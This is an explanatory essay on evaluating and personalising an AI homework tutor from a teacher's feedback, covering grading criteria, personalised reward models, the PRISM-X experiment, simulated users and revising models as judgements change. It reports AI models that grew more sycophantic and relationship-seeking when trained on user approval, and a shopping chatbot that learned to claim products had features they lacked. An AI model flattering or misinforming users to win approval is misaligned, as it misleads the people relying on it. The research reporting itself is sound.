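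One participant in the EvalGen study said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Twenty is reasonable for discovering criteria but too few to measure how well a check works. If a fifth of the replies are bad, a sample of 20 would contain only about four bad ones, and each would change coverage by about 25 percentage points. Even with the 100 replies in the worked example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89% for coverage and from 7% to 22% for the false failure rate.

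The number of bad replies matters most for measuring coverage. If they are rare, the teacher can look for them among conversations that pupils complained about, or send the tutor difficult messages. The teacher can use a sample collected this way to measure coverage, but not how often the tutor fails in ordinary use.

The user should also decide how strict each check needs to be. For "never confirm a wrong answer", she may want to catch almost every failure and accept some false alarms, while a check on tone can miss a few failures. A check that catches all 20 bad replies in a small sample could still miss about one in seven bad replies overall.

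No study has compared ways of deciding when to stop grading, so the numbers in this procedure are rules of thumb:

1. Write down the criteria before reading any replies, including what a good reply must not leave out.
2. Grade 20 varied replies and note a reason for each rejection. Add and reword criteria freely.
3. Continue in batches of ten. Freeze the criteria once two batches in a row have led to no new criterion and no change in what an old one means. Then regrade the earlier replies by the final wording.
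4. Build the checks from these grades. Measure them on fresh replies that include at least 20 bad ones, and look at each criterion separately.
5. Mix in ten replies from earlier batches without marking them. If the teacher contradicts herself on two of them, a check that agrees with her 80% of the time may be about as good as her own consistency allows.
6. Keep the criteria fixed while comparing two versions of the tutor, and grade replies from both versions in the same session. In Zhang and colleagues' study of research ideas, ratings of newly selected ideas were 0.29 points higher in the second round, but ratings of the unchanged idea had risen by 0.44. Without the unchanged idea, the researchers might have taken more generous grading for progress.

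*LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends recording each criterion with its definition and how its authors validated it. With the date and a few borderline replies attached, such a record also shows the teacher what she had decided when she froze the criteria. She should reopen them in any of these cases:

- A reply passes every check and still bothers her, or fails one and seems fine on a second reading.
- The developer retrains the tutor or changes its instructions, or pupils start sending new kinds of message. Shankar and colleagues warn that any such change can bring out criteria that nobody needed before.
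- Her verdicts on repeated replies move mostly in one direction. If they move both ways, she is probably just being inconsistent, and clearer wording or a second look will help more than new criteria.

If only the judge changes, the developer can keep her criteria. She should run the new judge on the replies she has already graded and remeasure coverage and false failure rate before relying on its scores.

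## Do people prefer the models trained on their own input?

A teacher may prefer not to use a retrained AI tutor even if it passes every test she wrote. Researchers have used three methods to test whether training on a person's input gives that person a better model. They hide some of the person's recorded choices and check whether a model trained on the rest can predict them. They have the person talk to several models, without saying which one was trained on her input, and ask which she likes best. They also ask whether she feels that the model understands her. So far, personal data has improved the predictions slightly or not at all. People prefer models trained on human feedback to models trained without it, but the preference is almost as strong when the feedback came from everyone as when it came from them. People can also feel well represented by a model that often disagrees with them.

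### Predicting a person's choices

The prediction test needs no new participants. A reward model is given two replies to the same message and must predict which one a particular person chose. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, but a better baseline is a reward model trained on everyone's choices, with no information about that person. *PEBS* (2026) trained such a model on PRISM, the ratings that Kirk and colleagues used for personalised fine-tuning. The model predicted the right reply 64.0% of the time for 278 people whose choices were not in its training data.

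In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a personalised reward model that reads some of a person's earlier choices and describes what she seems to want now. It turns this description into weighted criteria and uses them to score the two replies being compared. The researchers tested it on real users' choices from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. An earlier team had filtered this data for people whose preferences looked suitable for personalisation. All the reward models in the table have 8 billion weights.

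| Reward model | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled choices, no personal information | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| Three earlier personalised methods | 56.7% to 58.3% | 57.3% to 58.1% |
| Fine-tuned model plus a written profile of the user | 62.8% | 69.8% |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 scores per reply | 68.1% | 75.9% |

Three of the older personalised methods did worse than the pooled model, which ignores who the user is. P-GenRM beat the pooled model by 2.0 percentage points on PRISM and 5.5 on Chatbot Arena. When both used a model with 70 billion weights, it won by 2.8 and 2.3 points. The last row averages 16 scores based on the user's own history and eight based on similar users. Some of the gain may come from this averaging, which the pooled model did not use. But the user's own history helped too, because P-GenRM's accuracy on PRISM fell to 57.7% when it used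 only the eight similar users.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separated what people share from what is particular to each of them. Their reward model scores a reply for user *u* as

*r*ᵤ = *e* · (*v* + *d*ᵤ)

where *e* is a list of numbers representing the reply, *v* is a set of weights that all users share, and *d*ᵤ is the user's own adjustment to those weights. Setting every *d*ᵤ to zero turns it into a pooled model. On Community Alignment, a large set of comparisons from five countries, this changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a person's own weights predicted her choices no better than those of another user picked at random.

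A method that cannot detect personal preferences would give the same result, so the researchers tested theirs on data known to contain them. With 60 invented users who had different preferences, each user's own weights were 40 points more accurate than another user's. When the researchers planted two opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. The method would therefore have detected strong, consistent disagreements like these, but it could have missed weaker ones. It could also have missed preferences that vary by topic, such as short answers about cooking and long ones about politics, because *d*ᵤ is the same for every message. P-GenRM infers the user's preferences anew each time, which may be why it showed a small gain from personalization.

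Eldagla and colleagues also found why LoRe, an earlier personalised method, had seemed far more accurate. Its published code stored each chosen reply as plain text and each rejected reply as a list, so the rejected replies contained stray brackets and quotation marks that a model could use to identify them. When both replies had the same format, accuracy on new pairs fell from about 98% to about 59%.

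Even a genuine gain in accuracy may not lead to better replies. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had six reward models each choose the best of 16 replies to a message, then used an LLM judge to grade the chosen replies by the user's criteria. The models that had predicted PRISM users' choices most accurately were barely more likely to choose good replies (rank correlation 0.09). Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark had a somewhat higher correlation, 0.26, but six models are too few to show that the difference is real. The best score on that benchmark was 75.9%, which isn't comparable with the percentages in the table because a language model wrote one reply in each pair to meet the user's criteria and the other to break them.

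### Asking the same people two years later

In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues asked the users themselves, all of whom had contributed to PRISM in 2023. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people filled in a survey about their background and how they wanted AI models to behave. They then wrote messages to several models at once and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and each rating was linked to their profile. The samples from the UK and the US matched the census, though PRISM as a whole leaned towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

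In September 2025, 530 of these people, from 52 countries, came back to try models trained on the ratings. The share who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. But when they reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, but this result suggests that the training data was not badly out of date.

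Each participant compared four models:

- a generic one, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, as Meta had released it
- the same model after pooled fine-tuning on everyone's PRISM choices
- the same model after personalised fine-tuning with P-DPO, which gave it an embedding learned from that participant's choices
- a prompted Llama model, with 8 or 70 billion weights, whose system prompt described the participant.

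Each participant completed four rounds, each on a different subject: anything they liked, something connected with their values, a controversial issue, and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening message, saw a reply from every model and picked a favourite. They then chatted with all four models side by side for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. They also gave the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, though they didn't actually have to pay. The models had neutral names such as "Model A", and their positions on the screen changed at random.

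| Model | Favourite first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Personalised prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Participants clearly preferred the fine-tuned models, including when they talked about emotional wellbeing, a subject that PRISM had not covered. The personalised model, trained on each person's own choices, did only slightly better than the pooled one. When the favourite first reply came from one of these two models, it came from the personalised model about 53% of the time, a lead on the border of statistical significance. After the full conversation, there was no significant difference in how often participants ranked each of the two first. On the finer 100-point scale, the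 personalised model scored 1.5 points higher, a small but statistically significant difference.

Kirk and colleagues also asked participants which model seemed personalised. In 79% of rounds participants named the model they liked best, and they named the prompted model least often, although its instructions described the participant. People may have assumed that a reply they liked was meant for them, or liked replies that felt personal. Either way, whether a model seems personalised to a user is poor evidence of how its developers built it.

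Participants' behaviour was an even poorer guide to which model they preferred. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they named as their favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance among four models. A developer who judged the models by how much people used them would often have misread their preferences.

### What the fine-tuned models did differently

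The fine-tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds that a participant would pick the reply. At that rate, the fine-tuned models' 49 extra characters would raise their odds by about 25% over the generic model. The actual increase was 31% for the pooled model and 46% for the personalised one. The prompted model's replies were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, which would lower its odds by about 18%, close to the actual 20%.

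This is a rough calculation, but the researchers' own adjustment for length gave a similar result. The personalised model kept a significant lead over the generic one, the pooled model's lead shrank more, and the prompted model was no longer significantly behind in choices and rankings. So the prompted model may have lost mainly because its replies were short. However, a longer reply can contain more useful advice, so length is not always superficial.

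To see what else had changed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, specificity by 0.46, and relationship-seeking (acting like a friend and encouraging an emotional bond) by 0.63. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of any of these traits, even at equal length. One extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

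Multiplying each change by its effect on ratings gives a gain of about 2.2 points from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking. These figures are based on correlations, so they are only indicative. They suggest that people liked the fine-tuned models partly for a good reason, their more specific answers, and partly for sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which could harm them over months of use. User approval had also contributed to sycophancy in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. PRISM-X also found that flattery could build up within a conversation. When a participant became more flattering, the model's next reply tended to be more flattering too. The reverse also happened, though more weakly.

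The experiment lasted under an hour on average, so it could not measure long-term harm. But it does show that a person can sincerely prefer a model that flatters her more. If the teacher had asked for a tutor that is candid with pupils, her preference for a warmer version in a short test wouldn't show that this version was candid.

### Why personal data added so little

One possible reason is that participants largely wanted the same things. Kirk and colleagues had thought that training on people with conflicting wishes might make a model worse for each of them, but found no sign of this. The pooled model may also have adapted to individuals through the subjects they raised, especially if they raised the same ones again in 2025.

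The data was also sparse, with about 46 ratings per person in the original dataset. More data might help, but the study by Eldagla and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. Half of the people they sampled from Community Alignment had made at least 225 comparisons, and personal adjustments didn't improve predictions even for those with 250 or more. But those predictions came from a simple reward model, and a language model trained on as many choices from each person might still learn something useful.

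In PRISM-X, no participant tried a model carrying another participant's embedding. Such a model would have gone through the same training as the participant's own, so a preference between the two could come only from the embedding. Without this comparison, the personalized models' small lead over the pooled model could partly reflect some other difference between the two training methods.

The weak result for prompting is limited evidence about personal prompts in general, because the researchers used small open-weight models and did not try to optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with the strongest models. The content of the prompt also seems to matter. Prompts with only demographic facts received an average rating of 52, while those that also included a written profile received 59. The personalised fine-tuned model averaged 65. A teacher writing a personal prompt would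 therefore probably gain more from describing how she wants pupils taught than from giving her age.

Newer models have trouble using personal information too. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), five models wrote replies using facts about real chatbot users that human annotators considered relevant. The annotators judged 54.6% of these replies no better than generic ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only slightly above neutral on average, and some open-weight models did worse with the personal facts than without them.

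The same study suggests two reasons why a profile can make replies worse. Models drew unsupported conclusions from old chats, for instance inferring from a single translation request that someone "is learning French". They also used too many facts about the user, picking 40% to 60% of them for a given message when annotators considered only about 20% relevant. LLM judges rated the personalised replies more highly than the annotators did, and several open-weight judges favoured replies that openly mentioned a fact about the user.

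However, the annotators were not the users whose facts appeared in the replies, and only those users could say whether they found the replies better. The annotators also often disagreed, with a correlation of only about 0.33 between their ratings. Reward models trained on the ratings reached a correlation of about 0.3, close to how well one annotator's ratings predicted another's.

People may also have reasons to give explicit feedback even if it barely improves the model. Participants in PRISM-X rated how acceptable they found different ways to personalise a model. Methods based on ratings or stated preferences averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from chat history, demographics or psychological traits averaged 53.

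### Simulated users and self-consistency

Recruiting 530 people is expensive, so researchers often test personalised models on simulated users. Kirk and colleagues checked this practice by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave it the participant's demographics and what they had written about their values and how AI should behave. In one version, the simulated user read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same four subjects before ranking the models.

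Both versions gave nearly the same overall results as people did, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between the simulated and human scores for the four models. Both versions were much worse at picking an individual's favourite.

| Who picked the participant's favourite | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing among four models | 25% |
| Simulated user after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Simulated user reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
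| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% |

The last row shows how consistent participants were with themselves. They rated and ranked the models at the end of each round, and the model they rated highest was the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. We can't expect a simulation to agree with people more often than they agree with themselves, so 68.8% is a fairer target than 100%. The better simulation's agreement rate was about a third of the way from chance to 68.8%, and the other's was about a sixth of the way.

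People's consistency with themselves also affects how to interpret the accuracy of reward models. When ties are ignored, participants' ratings and rankings put nearly 79% of pairs of models in the same order. Participants judged whole conversations, so this figure isn't an exact limit on how accurately a reward model can predict choices between single replies. But it suggests that a reward model with 68% accuracy is closer to the best possible result than it looks. The limit could be even lower if people answered days apart.

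A simulation can get the overall ranking right without representing any individual participant's preferences. For example, if it simply favoured longer and more specific replies, as most participants tended to, it would put the four models in roughly the right order over nearly 2,000 rounds but mispredict the choices of people who wanted something else. Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users and people did respond similarly to length, specificity and sycophancy.

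Simulated users also had biases that people lacked. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first of the four models in its list best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%. People chose each of the four positions between 23% and 29% of the time. Simulated users tended to discuss subjects such as universal basic income, while only real people brought up abortion, immigration or recent events. Simulated users also flattered the models more than people did and wrote in more polished prose. Their conversations were especially alike when they discussed emotional wellbeing, the subject on which people's conversations varied most.

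The problem isn't limited to GPT-4o, an old model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users, each run by a different language model, with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong, which could change how often the AI system succeeded. They also often rated the system more favourably than people did. A simulated pupil who explains his confusion clearly and accepts every hint would make the homework tutor look better than it is.

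### Feeling represented by a model

Someone who has spent an hour shaping a model may judge it differently from someone who tries it in a blind test. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, studied this with 12 people in the UK, who each helped design an agent to answer questions about household energy as they would. The agents used GPT-5 with a written description of the person, without fine-tuning.

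Fell first drafted the description from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, the participant corrected it, answered questions about three imaginary situations, and compared these answers with the agent's. If the two differed too much, Fell updated the description and tried again. Later, the participant and the agent separately answered questions about new situations. The participant never saw how well these answers matched.

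Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but in the new situations, agreement between agents' and owners' answers ranged from full to almost none. Agents never chose a neutral answer, though people sometimes did, and agents gave strong answers more often. Agents also favoured general principles such as choice and transparency, while people mentioned specifics such as a sick child or a television programme. When asked about slowing the charging of electric cars to suit the power supply, every agent that took the opposite side from its owner supported the idea.

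Fell argues that taking part can produce overtrust, meaning more trust than a system's performance justifies. Participants had seen few tests, and most ended well because participants could correct the agent until it agreed with them. People also tend to find vague descriptions of themselves accurate, and to overvalue things they have helped to make. Some participants moved towards the agent's view. One had supported a rule that would push poorer households to use electricity at certain times. When the agent pointed out that this could make life harder for those households, the participant said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything".

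This may have been a reasonable change of mind, but it also made the agent look more accurate than it had been. Since people had few settled views on these energy questions, their answers in the later survey may not have been stable either. One participant opposed a cheaper tariff for poorer households in the interview, and the agent kept giving the answer it had learned there, but in the survey the participant was neutral about a proposal involving such a tariff.

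With 12 people and no comparison group, the study can't show that participation caused the overtrust. People might have been just as satisfied with an agent that someone else had prepared. To find out, researchers could have some people design their own agent and give others a finished one of equal quality, then compare how accurate each group thinks its agent is.

### A scale for perceived value alignment

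Researchers studying whether people feel understood have mostly written their own questions, so their results are hard to compare. Hegemann and colleagues developed a standard questionnaire, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale. They narrowed down a large pool of questions with the help of experts and 607 users, then confirmed the questionnaire's structure with 259 other people. The full version has 13 statements, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the short form has six.

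Eight statements measure value understanding, such as whether the system "can put itself in my shoes". The other five measure value manifestation, or whether the system's actions and results fit what the user wanted. These five are worded negatively, for example "led me away from what I wanted", so researchers reverse the answers before averaging them. The overall score is the average of the two parts. A tutor that scores 4.5 on understanding and 2.5 on manifestation gets 3.5 overall, which hides that it seems to understand users but does not do what they want.

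To test whether the scale could detect misalignment, the researchers showed people good and bad versions of the same system. In one pair, a travel assistant was asked to plan a budget trip to London. The good version did so, while the bad one planned an expensive trip to London, Ontario. In the other pair, a self-driving car turned left carefully or riskily. The table shows the differences in standard deviations.

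| Comparison | Value manifestation | Value understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong London | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Careful or risky car | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Scores for manifestation changed much more with the system's behavior than scores for understanding, which fell only slightly when the car took risks. A developer who asked users only whether they felt understood could therefore miss a serious fault. Both scores also correlated with trust, at about 0.6, so a good score may partly reflect general confidence in the system.

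Participants watched or read about these systems rather than using them, and nobody has yet published results from people rating models trained on their own input. One statement on the scale is that the system and the user have "similar identities", which makes little sense for a homework tutor. The scale also has no typical scores for comparison, so the teacher could use it to compare two versions of the tutor but not to decide whether one is good enough. Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers might train models on the scores, but warn that a model could then learn to seem understanding when it isn't. They recommend combining the scale with measures that don't depend on the user's impression.

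### Testing preference and intention separately

A blind preference shows that a person likes one model's replies more than another's when she doesn't know which one learned from her. It doesn't show that either model does what she intended, because one of four models comes first even if all four fail. In PRISM-X, participants chose what to talk about within each subject, and nobody asked them beforehand what a good reply would have to do. Their preferences may have reflected intentions, taste or both.

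The teacher can separate these with a small experiment. For each of 20 new pupil messages, she first writes down what a good tutor should do. The developer then collects replies from three versions of the tutor: one from before training, one trained on the teacher's feedback, and one trained the same way on a colleague's feedback. The teacher picks her favourites without knowing which version wrote them. On another day, she marks whether each reply does what she wrote down.

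| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| She prefers her own version, and it follows her intention more often | The training worked as she meant it to |
| She prefers her own version, but it follows her intention no more often | She likes its style, or what she wrote down left out something that matters to her |
| Her own version follows her intention more often, but she prefers another | What she asked for is not quite what she wants, or the training made the replies worse in some other way |
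| Her own version and her colleague's do equally well, and both beat the old tutor | The two teachers want much the same thing and could share the work |

With 20 messages, she can detect only large differences. She would have to prefer one of two tutors at least 15 times before chance became an unlikely explanation. She would need more than 2,000 comparisons to have a good chance of detecting a split of 53 to 47, like the one between the fine-tuned models in PRISM-X. A difference that small would hardly matter to her in daily use, and a model fine-tuned on input pooled with her colleagues' would probably serve her about as well. But if a tutor gives away the answer in five of the 20 replies, she can see that at once by checking the replies against what she wrote down, whichever tutor she prefers.

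## Revising a model when its user's judgments change

Suppose a teacher trains the tutor in September and regrades some of its old replies in December. She now accepts a reply she had rejected, which gave a pupil the first line of a calculation. The developer could add the new grade to the training data and retrain, but whether that helps depends on why she changed her grade.

| Why her answer changed | Example | What the developer should do |
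|---|---|---|
| She changed her mind | She now thinks a first line is a fair hint | Update the rule, regrade the old examples it affects, and retrain |
| She saw the consequences | Pupils who got the first line did better on the next test | Keep her standard and correct her grades for replies of this kind |
| Noise | She was tired, or the case is too close to call | Leave the model alone and ask again later |

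The two grades look the same in all three cases, so the developer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

### How often people contradict themselves

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how steady people's moral choices are. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, based on eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They answered 60 of these questions per session, in up to five sessions within two weeks. Six of the questions came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who started, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The results cover only these 404, who were probably more conscientious than most.

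For each repeated question, the researchers counted the patient a person chose most often as that person's usual answer. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. If each answer is independent, any two answers from someone who departs 6% of the time will differ about 11% of the time, rising to 32% for someone who departs 20% of the time. With the six to ten answers collected per question, a person who tossed a coin each time would depart from her usual answer about 34% to 38% of the time.

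People were less consistent when some features favored one patient and some the other, and when their other answers implied that the two patients were almost equally deserving. A teacher will probably also reverse their judgments mostly in borderline cases, such as the reply that stops at 8/12 + 3/12.

In a smaller test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI replies to questions from their own chat histories, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same reply again in 68% of 75 comparisons. Strong preferences lasted more often (74%) than slight ones (59%).

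### Unstable answers and unstable rules

Someone can waver on close cases while still weighing the features the same way. To distinguish wavering from a change in weights, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, estimating how much each feature counted. They applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often the models' predictions agreed, corrected for chance. High agreement means that the person's decision rule stayed much the same, even if a few answers changed. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but only slightly (rank correlation −0.12).

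The researchers split participants at the median on both measures:

| | Steadier rule | Less steady rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

A median split puts about half of the participants in the less steady group however consistent everyone is, so these numbers don't show how common instability is. But the groups did behave differently. People with steadier answers came to rely more on the features that mattered most to them. Their preferences may have settled with practice, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut. The 55 people with a steady rule but unsteady answers weighed many features at once, which makes close calls more likely. The 153 in the last group kept changing how much each feature counted, and they answered faster than the 55, which suggests they thought less about their answers.

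Some of the apparent change in people's rules may be noise. Each statistical model was based on 60 answers, so a few careless ones could shift its estimates. This may partly explain why the two kinds of instability so often occurred together.

Instability also made people harder to predict. Neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group less steady on both measures than for the group steadier on both. The researchers then trained networks on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the least steady group, errors became more frequent as more questions passed after training, and this increase was clear for three of the four sessions used for training. Constant noise wouldn't make errors more frequent over time, so either these people's standards moved or they answered more carelessly in later sessions. Keswani and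 colleagues point out that records of choices can't show which happened, because they leave out people's reasons.

### Ratings that change after people use the advice

People may also revise a judgement because they learn how the advice turned out. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension for two weeks. After each chatbot conversation about a topic such as homework, shopping or travel, the extension asked for ratings. If a later email seemed related, it showed the conversation again and asked whether they would now rate it differently. The extension captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

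| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Most changes were for the worse, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). With five independent tests, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one significant result even if nothing had changed. A related email doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice, and asking people whether they want to change a rating may encourage them to change it.

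The interviews are more informative than the averages. One participant told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, and one of them said it had been repealed. Another raised an accuracy rating after consulting several papers on the subject. Both learned something about the reply, but neither seems to have changed what they wanted from a chatbot.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment to test how learning the consequences of a decision affects people's ratings of a chatbot. They asked 200 people to shop for a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the product details, but the shoppers couldn't. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

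Two versions of the chatbot were fine-tuned with DPO on the choices of a simulated customer. For one version, the customer judged the service straight after the conversation, and for the other, the customer first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. The regret rate is based on whether buyers wanted to return the product.

| Version | First rating, out of 5 | Second rating | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
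| Trained on immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Trained on judgements after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly equal, so a developer who collected only those would have missed the difference. Training on immediate judgements had taught the chatbot to claim that products had features they lacked. The shoppers' requirement stayed the same, so their second ratings corrected their first.

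Simulated outcomes save the developer from waiting for real ones, but they work best when success is easy to define. It is simpler to determine whether a television has 8K resolution than whether a pupil will remember fractions in a month. The teacher can instead delay a few of her grades until she has seen the pupils' next test.

### Why general statements outlast single judgements

In PRISM-X, 92% of participants still endorsed the statements they had written two years earlier, which seems to conflict with evidence that people contradict themselves within a fortnight. This is partly because PRISM-X participants could see their old statements, while Keswani and colleagues repeated questions without showing the old answers. When Kirk and colleagues let participants edit their statements, 47% did, although the edits were mostly small. The only theme that became significantly more common was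 a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% of participants to 50%.

A user's general principles can also stay the same while her judgements of single cases change. *Constructive Alignment* describes preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values. The deeper layers last longer, and each is compatible with many different choices. "Help pupils to think for themselves" fits both the teacher's September grade and her December one, because it doesn't settle whether the first line of a calculation gives too much away. She could sincerely endorse the principle for years while changing her mind about how much help is too much. The developer can therefore review the teacher's general principles rarely, but should recheck the borderline cases more often.

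### What a 15% reversal rate does to a model's score

Suppose the developer repeats 100 pass-or-fail questions and the teacher reverses herself on 15. Assume that she has a usual answer to every question, that none of these has changed, and that she gives it each time with the same probability *p*, whatever she said before. She contradicts herself when one of her two answers is the usual one and the other isn't:

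2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.15

*p* = (1 + √0.7) / 2 = 0.918

A model that always gave her usual answer would therefore agree with about 92% of her grades. Her slips are unpredictable, so no model could be expected to do better.

The limit is lower if her uncertainty is concentrated in a few cases. Suppose she is sure about 70 of the questions and effectively grades the other 30 at random. She would again reverse herself on about 15, but the best model would agree with only 85% of her grades (70 plus half of 30). If all her reversals are noise, the limit lies between 85% and the limit under the first assumption. Under that first assumption, a model that agrees with 80% of her grades matches her usual answer on about 86% of questions.

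By the same arithmetic, a model's accuracy could exceed the rate at which people repeat their own judgments. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, close to the 74% of strong preferences that people repeated. It may still have room to improve, because the limit would be about 85% under the first assumption.

If all 15 reversals are changes of mind, the developer should retrain. A model that reproduced the teacher's old answers perfectly would agree with only 85% of her new ones, while a retrained model could in principle reach 100%. Asking her the 15 questions a third time helps to distinguish changes of mind from noise. Each third answer should match the second if she changed her mind, but is equally likely to match the first or second if the reversals were noise. If 12 or more match the second, noise alone is an unlikely explanation.

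These calculations assume that she doesn't remember her earlier answers. The 15% is also an estimate from 100 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 23%.

### Where users want to see and change a model's instructions

The quickest way to act on a changed judgement is to edit the system prompt, if the user has access to it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 109 people, most of whom used AI at least several times a week. In at least some situations, 89% wanted to see system prompts, and 79% wanted some influence over them, but only 8% wanted to edit them without restriction. More people preferred to set their preferences (20%), choose between ready-made options (15%) or have the prompt adapt automatically (14%). One participant explained, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI".

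The most popular times to see the instructions were at first use (60%), after an update (55%) and on demand in the settings (55%). Of those who wanted influence over the instructions, 47% wanted to make changes in the settings, 38% at first use, 36% at the start of a new session and 22% when the model did something unexpected, which is when a user is most likely to notice that her instructions no longer fit.

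These are survey answers, and Neumann and colleagues cite research showing that most people never change default settings. A settings page may go unused unless something prompts people to open it. The teacher might get a page that lists the tutor's rules in plain language, and a message whenever the developer changes one. She should also know which rules she can't override. Instructions from the model's maker and the developer usually take priority over a user's, so she could edit a rule and see no effect. Automatic adaptation needs the most care, because it can turn answers she gave one evening when she was tired into a lasting rule without asking her.

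### A procedure for revision

Nobody has tested the following steps together, but each addresses a problem that researchers have found.

1. **Repeat some old questions.** Keep mixing unmarked replies from earlier batches into new ones, as when the teacher built her checks, and include borderline cases, where reversals are most likely.
2. **Ask for a reason when she reverses herself.** Show her both answers after she has given the second. In *CAPTURE* (2026), 40 people used an AI system for two to three weeks and labelled each preference it had recorded as genuine, temporary, specific to one context, or incorrect. The teacher could use the same labels, plus one for "I found out what happened".
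3. **Delay some ratings.** Have her grade a sample of replies immediately and again after the pupils' next test. Add a few replies with no new information about the outcome, to show how much her grades move anyway.
4. **Make the smallest change that fits the reason.** A slip needs no change, and a judgement that applies only before exams needs a condition in the rule. If she has changed her mind, replace the old rule instead of adding a new one beneath it. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of whether models keep up with changing preferences, links their mistakes to a tendency to favour earlier evidence over newer.
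5. **Keep every version.** Save the model, its instructions and its training examples, with the date, the reason for the change and its expected effect. Neumann and colleagues recommend such a log for system prompts, including who approved each change and how to undo it. Prompts can change quickly. In July 2025, xAI deleted an instruction that let its Grok chatbot make politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, then added a similar one three days later.
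6. **Retest earlier cases.** *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) uses a language model to revise principles. It gives the model the comparisons that a principle got wrong and those it got right, with an instruction to fix the first without breaking the second. Retraining needs the same check. In *Group Preference Collapse in Personalized Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), researchers updated models for ten groups of users in turn, using only the newest group's data each time, and accuracy for the groups they had updated earlier fell.
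7. **Allow her to go back.** Keep the previous version ready to run, and ask her about the change again after a few weeks, since she may regret it even if every test passes.

### The latest judgement or the most considered one

Even after ruling out noise, the developer has to decide which judgement counts. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger.

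The case for obeying a user's latest request is that it's her life, and she may know something now that she didn't before. A model that keeps following an old judgment can also hold a person back. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, from a time when he endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would keep encouraging those ways of thinking even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

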